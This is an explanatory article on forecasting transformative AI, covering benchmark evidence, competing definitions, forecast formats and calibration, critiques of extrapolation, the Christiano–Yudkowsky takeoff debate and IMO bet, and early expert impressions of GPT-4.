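# Forecasting Transformative AI from Early Systems

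## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

Forecasting transformative AI means using today's AI systems to judge what later, stronger systems will be able to do, when, and how much they will change society. Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters draw on test scores, the growing size and cost of AI models, surveys of researchers, economic models, and their own experience of using the systems. Many of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and technical progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than most forecasts of it.

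In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI, joined LEAP, a panel whose members regularly make numerical forecasts about AI. Todd expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

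FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. According to the research group Epoch AI's documentation page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model may run Python code, and it can read and write at most a million tokens (word fragments) per problem. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and none if it is wrong or missing. Forecasts about benchmarks usually concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

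### From a test score to a changed society

A forecast that starts with today's AI and ends with its effect on the world goes through four steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. Observe an early system, meaning the AI that exists when the forecaster writes.
2. Predict the capabilities of a later system.
3. Predict when some system will cross a threshold that matters, such as doing all of a programmer's work.
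4. Predict what society will do with a system past that threshold.

Todd's FrontierMath estimate covers only the first two of the four steps. A claim that AI will transform the economy by 2040 requires all four, and each can fail in a different way.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 27.1% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and that GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that spends more computing effort on each question, scored 38.0%. Two forecasters who each started from a different one of these scores would disagree about current capabilities before making any assumptions about the future.

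The test can be faulty too. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, by Epoch AI's count. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so some of the climb to 94% may reflect corrections to the test. Todd's estimate was still wrong, because OpenAI had already reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 in April, before the corrections.

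A developer may also have seen a benchmark's answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI could see with its results on those Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%. One would not expect this pattern if access to the solutions were inflating the scores.

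The forecaster also has to predict the later system's capability, which requires assuming that some pattern will continue, and that pattern may change. When Todd made the LEAP estimate, progress had sped up since 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often assumed a pace between the slower and faster ones, and the faster pace continued. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, shows this with MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many frontier models then scored in the high 80s, too close together for their scores to distinguish them clearly, let alone support a trend line.

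A harder problem is that skill on one task may be a poor guide to skill on another. Karnofsky points out in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. Mathematics offers a more recent example. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. The score on problems with known answers was 94%.

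Yet the 3% would be a bad guide to what AI could do with more resources. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom object that announced successes don't show how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. That seems right about success rates, but it matters less for judging whether AI can solve such problems at all.

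Because scores behave like this, some forecasters prefer to extrapolate an underlying quantity, usually training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on hardware prices and investment, which makes it easier to project than a test score. But Sarma and colleagues caution that the same amount of compute can yield quite different abilities, so forecasters still need a way to estimate capability from compute.

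Even if a capability forecast is right, someone still has to decide which capabilities would be enough to make AI transformative. Karnofsky compares this sort of forecasting to watching a pot of water that has no bubbles yet but has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit and will boil at 212°. The comparison makes forecasting look easier than it is, because we know the boiling point of water but not the corresponding threshold for AI.

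The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will be developed, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original method relied on the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

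The choice has a large effect on the forecast date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required task length from three years to one year after being impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, so on a plain exponential trend the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The lower requirement and faster measured progress helped move Kokotajlo's forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 in one quarter.

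The last step is from AI capability to its effects on society. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse: a system with the capability first exists, products and workplaces adopt it, and its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole became more productive. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and very capable AI might help with its own adoption, so the gaps may be shorter for AI. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

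A forecaster can also be badly wrong about capability but do well on social effects. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, and as of October 2026 AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment.

### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

Disagreements about dates are often disagreements about the threshold. Three terms cover most of the literature.

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that later authors often make this definition measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. Karnofsky's own forecasts focus on one route to transformative AI, which is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science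 and technology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. Others reserve it for systems that set and pursue their own goals, or that match an educated adult across all the main cognitive domains. An AI company could have AGI in the first sense while the economy outside the company had not changed.

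The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than the RAND study's definition of AGI because it covers every task instead of most work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. An older survey, which Sarma and colleagues cite, used HLMI for machines that match an ordinary person in most occupations, so forecast dates for HLMI are not always comparable.

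The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the surveyed researchers' median date for HLMI was 2047. When the question asked instead about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later. One would expect the two dates to be close, since occupations are made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time it takes to put the machines to work. Karnofsky, looking at a gap of almost 80 years in an earlier round of the survey, concluded that respondents simply weren't thinking very hard.

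### Single numbers, distributions and scenarios

Todd's 32% is a point forecast, a single number that doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to many possible outcomes. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a bit more than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

The median of this distribution is 2060, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The single most likely year (the mode) is earlier, somewhere between 2036 and 2060, if the probability per year changes smoothly. Karnofsky's numbers put roughly 10 percentage points in the 15 years to 2036, or 0.7 per year; about 40 in the next 24 years, or 1.7 per year; and about 17 in the last 40 years of the century, or 0.4 per year. The mode often comes before the median in forecasts of new technology, because a technology can arrive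 only so soon but can be delayed indefinitely. The distribution has no average date, since some of the remaining third of the probability is that transformative AI never arrives.

A scenario describes one path through the future in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It runs from then to the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. Todd explains that this was the authors' most likely path and that their median was later, although readers often took the title for their central estimate. A scenario is very unlikely to come true in every detail, but its near-term numbers can still be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

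Many forecasts are also conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If governments slowed development, a missed date would not count against the forecast.

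### Which forecasts anyone can check

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are easy to check. The median respondent in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was poor. One accurate or inaccurate forecast is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a forecasting method.

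We want to know a forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, but poor calibration sometimes shows before any of them resolve. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was what share of the other entrants in a programming contest the best AI would beat by 2027. The ranges were so narrow that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

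Forecasts of transformative AI mostly have no track record. Karnofsky contrasts them with election forecasts, which cover months, draw on hundreds of polls and can be compared with how well polls did before. A forecast of transformative AI covers decades and concerns something with no precedent. Even its arrival would reveal little about who had been forecasting well. If it came in 2030, Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 would look low, but a single event can't show whether the estimate was wrong or whether something with a 10% chance happened.

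A few forecasts of drastic change now have dates close enough to check, including the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That forecast will still be hard to judge because the threshold depends on whether a company would prefer its human researchers or its AI systems if it had to choose. No company is likely to make that choice just to test a forecast, so judges will have to infer the answer from indirect signs, such as how much faster research goes with AI than without it.

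## The dispute over whether early systems can warn of later ones

Since the 1960s, critics have objected to using early AI systems to predict later ones. Some thought that early successes made people expect too much of AI, while others think that the failings of early systems make people expect too little.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades arguing for the first complaint, that early successes in AI give no reason to expect full AI to follow. In the 1960s, AI researchers were trying to build intelligence out of explicit rules and treated their early successes as the first step towards full AI. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, calls this the first-step fallacy and credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming it. A success is a first step only if the same path leads all the way to the goal, and the success itself can't show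 that it does. Dreyfus compares this to climbing a hill, which gives no assurance of reaching the sky.

This criticism holds up well against the AI of the 1960s. Hand-written rules fell short of the field's goals, and researchers moved to neural networks that learn from data. Dreyfus already treated the dispute as over in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), where he called the book "a view of a bygone period of history". But the 2012 article also claims that there is no reason to think AI is getting closer, or that it is possible at all. The argument removes only one reason to expect success, so it doesn't support that claim or give any reason to expect failure.

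Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would be extremely dangerous, explains why early successes in AI are often misleading. People don't know how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without techniques that carry over to anything else. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) read the Go program AlphaGo differently. Its methods looked fairly general, so its success suggested that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. On this view, a forecaster needs to know how a system did a task, as well as whether it did.

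### Changes that no trend line contains

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued, in an essay called "More Is Different", that enough of the same thing can produce something different in kind. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt borrowed the title for a series of posts on AI. The central one, Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), describes four cases:

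- **Storage, around 1995.** A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Cheaper storage made it practical for machines to learn from large collections of data.
- **Computing power, around 2015.** Neural networks lose to simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce and pull far ahead when both are plentiful.
- **Learning from a prompt, 2020.** Large language models could pick up a task from a few examples, although nobody had trained them to do so. This is an emergent ability, one that is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones.
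- **"Grokking", 2021.** Networks memorised a set of mathematical exercises within 1,000 training steps but failed on new ones. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to solve the new ones too.

Steinhardt's first premise is that growth in resources has repeatedly changed AI in ways that weren't extensions of earlier trends. The second is that the gaps between such changes are shrinking. Extrapolating this pattern implies that trends will break more and more often, so extrapolation itself will fail more often.

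The second premise is the weak one. Steinhardt concedes that the list probably suffers from selection and from a bias towards recent events, and grokking is surely a smaller change than the rise of machine learning. A reader of the post objected that evidence that trends break isn't evidence that some other method predicts the breaks. Steinhardt replied that neither approach was superior. He estimates that machine learning researchers typically rely about 95% on data and 5% on philosophical argument, and he would prefer something closer to half and half. He later argued that empirical findings often hold across such changes. Together, these points support putting wider ranges on forecasts, but not giving up on trends.

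Karnofsky doubts that there is a suitable trend to extrapolate. Projecting how impressive AI will become requires a scale, some sign that AI moves along it regularly, and a point on it that marks transformative AI. School grades would work as a scale if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-level research. But AI might instead match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it could reach a fourth-grader's level just before it becomes transformative. Experts also disagree about where AI stands now. Karnofsky describes one researcher calling a result huge while another called it a minor advance.

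Researchers have since built measures that might serve as the scale, such as the time horizon. These measures show a fairly regular trend, but forecasters still haven't agreed on the point that marks transformative AI.

### Starting from the task instead

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but argues that there is nothing to extrapolate for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil expects most of the future economic gains to come from those tasks.

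Guesses based on current abilities have a poor record. In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged which jobs computers could take over, based partly on whether a programmer could write down rules for the work. Over the next decade, AI systems learned to do many tasks for which nobody had written rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering.

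Erdil starts from the human brain. Whatever resources the brain uses must be enough for any mental task that people can do. An AI would therefore have enough if it had:

1. about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second while running;
2. about 10²⁴ operations for training, which is the same rate kept up for the billion seconds or so that a person lives by the age of 30;
3. as much data as a person takes in while growing up;
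4. a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

For most tasks, developers already have the first three but lack the algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that its search used far less than the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total when Erdil wrote. He assumes that the number of operations needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between that total and 10⁴⁵. He also assumes that the total will grow by three factors of ten by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten to cover, so the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. (Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or 16%.) Erdil halves the 20% in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

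This result depends mostly on the assumption about the even spread. If the upper limit were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same calculation would give 50%. Erdil also thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Erdil's prediction about the order in which AI will master tasks seems more useful. Evolution has given people very efficient ways of seeing and moving, but much less help with science. AI should therefore catch up sooner in scientific reasoning than in physical work, although one influential study of jobs had treated scientific skill as protection against automation by language models. AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit Erdil's ordering, but they can't show whether 10% was a good estimate. The best-known forecast based on the brain's resources is also unresolved. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined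 an estimate of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computing and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks early systems are a better guide than these critics believe. He and Yudkowsky debated the point at length in late 2021. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of part of that debate, calls Christiano a gradualist, someone who expects progress without sharp jumps. Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change around human-level AGI.

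Christiano looks at how results in a field have grown with the effort people put into it, checks how much effort they are adding now, and projects from there. His economic reasoning is that if many groups are competing to build something valuable, somebody will probably build a mediocre version before anybody builds an excellent one. AI that nearly transforms the economy should therefore arrive before AI that does transform it, and people should have time to notice.

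According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky answers that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once you know what to plot, even if it didn't at the time. Steinhardt's storage example fits both views. Scientists proposed statistical translation in 1949, and IBM published its first such model in 1988. The price of storage fell a long way over the 1980s, but a forecaster plotting it in 1985 would also have needed to know that expensive storage was holding back machine translation.

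The main disagreement is therefore whether anyone can tell in advance which quantity to track. Christiano's reasoning works best for crowded fields whose products already sell, because both effort and results are visible there. It gives less reason to expect warning from a neglected field that suddenly attracts money.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is mainly about a different kind of warning. He was answering people who proposed waiting to work on AI safety until AGI looked closer. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. He argues that although smoke under a door is better evidence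 of a fire than an alarm is, the alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

His argument about AGI goes roughly like this:

1. Even leading experts often fail to see a technology coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before helping to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw one three years later.
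2. The date depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks with their own knowledge and tools.
3. People can explain away any milestone short of AGI, as they did with chess.
4. Most people won't act on a disputable sign until they know that others accept it.

No event before AGI itself will make it common knowledge that AGI is near, so anyone who waits for one will wait too long.

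Two surprises from the history of physics and engineering are weak evidence for the first premise, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the wait did turn out to be fifty years. He argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. He also describes one small test of how much experts can foresee. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50 to 60% on these puzzles, and within a few months a new method had reached about 70%.

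The essay claims both that the signs are ambiguous and that people won't agree on them. People might disagree even if the signs were clear. A forecaster who only wants a good probability doesn't need others to accept it.

Katja Grace, who runs the large surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021. She agreed that a single decisive alarm was unlikely but argued that people often act on dangers without one, as evidence builds up and concern gradually becomes respectable. Yudkowsky's own essay offers some support for this, because the events it lists as changing what people could say about AI risk include three that were not advances in AI: a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk's tweets about the book, and the public support of the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

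### Canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed using AI milestones as early warnings of superintelligence, much as coal miners once used canaries to detect bad air. His candidates included self-driving cars, AI doctors, and systems that can formulate their own learning problems. Until AI reached those milestones, he argued, there was no reason to fear that superintelligence was close.

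A good canary, or early warning milestone, has to be easy to recognise, come well before the thing it warns of, and be hard to reach by a shortcut. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone described a way of choosing canaries in 2021. Experts list the milestones on the way to some outcome and draw arrows from each one to the others it would help to bring about. Milestones with many outgoing arrows are the best candidates, because reaching one should make several others easier. However, the diagram can only contain what the experts already believe. If AI reaches a canary by an unexpected route, as Deep Blue did with chess, the other milestones may be no closer. AI could also become transformative without reaching the canary first. Companies face the same difficulty when they write milestones into their safety policies, as Anthropic has done with a threshold for how much AI speeds up research.

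The record so far mostly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts that people proposed chess, Go, the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation), making art and driving cars as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has now done all of these, and none led to wide agreement that AGI was near. Some individuals did change their minds. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had counted Go among the last things we would see before AGI and became "far more worried" when AI mastered it. Another reader had heard only predictions that Go would take ten more years, and asked who had ever called it a sign of imminent AGI.

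That exchange shows why it helps to write down the canary and what seeing it would change. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI progress has a "speed limit", names a canary in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He says that if AI trained on games became much better at open-ended tasks, that would count heavily against his view. Christiano had gone further a few years earlier by putting numbers on how much he would change his own views.

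### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. About 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for a question on which their views led to different predictions, and the best one they found was about this contest. Yudkowsky had suggested others, such as whether the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world, but they couldn't find a clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled in time.

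*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both thought an AI probably wouldn't win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads. He wrote that a gold win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to far stronger systems) from 30% to 50%.

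In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025 a version of its Gemini model worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had entered officially. OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its proofs. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen that year.

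Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result provides log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. Someone who began with equal confidence in both forecasters would move to odds of two to one, or 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

A question like this usually produces very little evidence. If 16% was the right probability, each question would yield an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. Going from even odds to 95% confidence takes about 4.25 bits, or roughly 85 independent questions of the same kind.

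Even one bit overstates how much the result helps to compare theories, because neither forecast followed closely from a theory. Christiano said in advance that the question had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since theorem proving had attracted little investment, and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, he recalled that gold had at first seemed to him totally out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, not new AI results. He attributed his first guess to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. But he also wrote that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he had misjudged AI as well.

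The medal was also a noisy measure. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google had announced in May that a Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30, and its 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The gold therefore provided little new evidence about how hard a problem AI could solve. It did provide evidence of reliability, since each model submitted one proof per problem and its proofs of the five solved problems had no logical gaps.

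How the models won gold was probably more informative than the medal itself. Christiano had mainly worried that a specialised theorem prover would win in a year when the problems happened to suit it. OpenAI's researchers instead described a general-purpose language model working without tools, in posts that Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. One of them, Noam Brown, added that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Traders on prediction markets had also thought gold unlikely that year, as Mowshowitz (2025) notes in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

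Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been among the doubters. In 2021 Wei predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that in his first week at OpenAI he still thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely. Yudkowsky had warned in his essay that people outside the leading project wouldn't see a breakthrough coming, but in this case many people inside the project didn't see it coming either.

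## Written predictions by close observers

People who use a new AI system early often write down what they think will come next. They try the system on many kinds of task, ask what the obvious improvements would be, and reason forward from there. They don't need a trend line or formula, so they can predict things that nobody measures, such as how doctors or students will use AI. But it is hard to tell which of them predict well.

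### First impressions of GPT-4

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck spent several months with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, starting before its public release. In March 2023 they published a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Their method was to invent unusual tasks and judge the answers themselves. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* describes several of them:

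- They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top.
- They asked for a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
- They asked for a program that draws a unicorn. Then they deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the program draw a unicorn again, which it did.
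- They asked for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president.

The case for such tests is that nobody is likely to have written the answers before, so a model can't copy them. GPT-4 also did well in fields as different as law, medicine and drawing. Bubeck's team inferred that it had a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and was a step towards AGI.

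Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of companies using the research paper format for publicity. He pointed out that its introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. Selected examples don't show how often a model fails at similar tasks. A controlled test would have fixed the tasks and the scoring in advance, varied details such as the number of eggs, and compared the model's answers with people's. The unicorn test came closest to this, because GPT-4 couldn't have used a memorised drawing to identify the missing part.

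Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because Microsoft had used an unreleased version that it described as more powerful than the public one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, added that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so nobody could check whether GPT-4 had already seen similar problems. He also thought the claim that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete AGI was too vague to test, and asked whether a calculator would qualify.

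These objections matter more if the paper is read as a forecast than if the question is whether GPT-4 was impressive, which millions of users soon confirmed for themselves. "A step towards AGI" gives no date or number of remaining steps, so it is open to Dreyfus's objection about first steps. Bubeck said that GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't. That shows his expectations had been too low, but he would have learned more if he had written them down as a list.

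### Twenty experts with early access

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, first used GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 and was so struck by it that he asked other people to think about its consequences. In *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, Horvitz (2023) describes how this led to the AI Anthology. He gave twenty experts from fields such as law, medicine, history and mathematics three case studies and confidential access to GPT-4, then asked them how the technology might contribute to human flourishing and how society could best guide it.

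Those questions invite hopes and advice more than forecasts, and neither asks for a date or a probability. Many of the answers are consistent with almost any outcome. Acemoglu (2023), in *What should we want from machines?*, describes a scenario in which many people "could" lose their jobs. DiCerbo (2023), in *AI, education, and humanity*, writes that language models "may help" more students learn through dialogue.

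In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematics and many other fields, if used properly. He assumed that people would combine it with tools such as proof checkers and internet search. He made this prediction even though GPT-4's mathematics at the time often looked expert but turned out to be nonsense when he read it line by line.

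Tao was roughly right about when AI would become a good co-author, but he underestimated how much it would do on its own. In September 2024 he was still comparing the best model to a mediocre graduate student. In March 2026 he published a paper on a problem in classical analysis where, as AI Beat's *The 2026 Prediction* (2026) recounts, ChatGPT Pro proved an inequality that had held him up. ChatGPT also supplied an argument based on a theorem he hadn't known. AI Beat concluded that AI was trustworthy for narrow problems whose answers are easy to check. By September that conclusion was too modest, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao now worried that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem could set off a massive AI effort to finish it first.

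In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), the historian Ada Palmer imagined a Shakespeare class in 2028 whose students direct three versions of a scene with AI producing the video. In August 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra looked for a coherent four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt, and reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Palmer's students would have an easier task because they could correct the AI as they went, so the prediction for 2028 still looks reasonable.

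Forecasts about professions are harder to check. In *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?*, Wachter (2023), who chairs a large department of medicine, was confident that GPT-4 would automate much of hospitals' billing, documentation and scheduling. He also wrote that "one can imagine" a single radiologist doing the work of five, but declined to say whether the benefits would take two years or twenty. His caution was sensible, because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiologists' jobs by 2021, and by 2025 it had not. Wachter's view has since become more definite. KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) introduces his new book, whose subtitle begins "How AI Is Transforming Health Care". The subtitle shows that he still believes the forecast, but not how much of the work AI has taken over.

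The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had spent a decade asking why no phone app could photograph a legal document and explain what to do about it. In *AI's Striding Edge*, Hadfield (2023) thought that much wider access to legal advice was "not so far off". Chatbots can now read a photographed contract and explain it in seconds. Hadfield also wanted tools that check the relevant cases and statutes, and licensing rules that let such tools serve the public. Whether the prediction has come true depends on how much of this one thinks wider access requires.

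In mental health, Insel was right that people would turn to chatbots for support, but he was less prepared for the consequences. Insel (2023), in *Generative AI and mental health*, argued that therapy chatbots "should not be dismissed", despite receiving a GPT-4 response that AI was unlikely to replace therapists entirely. He later wrote for MindSite News that this might be the year when more people turned to chatbots than to human therapists for support. In his 2023 essay he had asked for evidence of safety but mostly treated people's willingness to confide in a machine as an advantage. By October 2025, in *The Problem with ChatGPT Therapy*, Insel (2025) was describing the chatbot's appeal as "seduction" and calling for immediate safeguards.

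### Writing the future a year at a time

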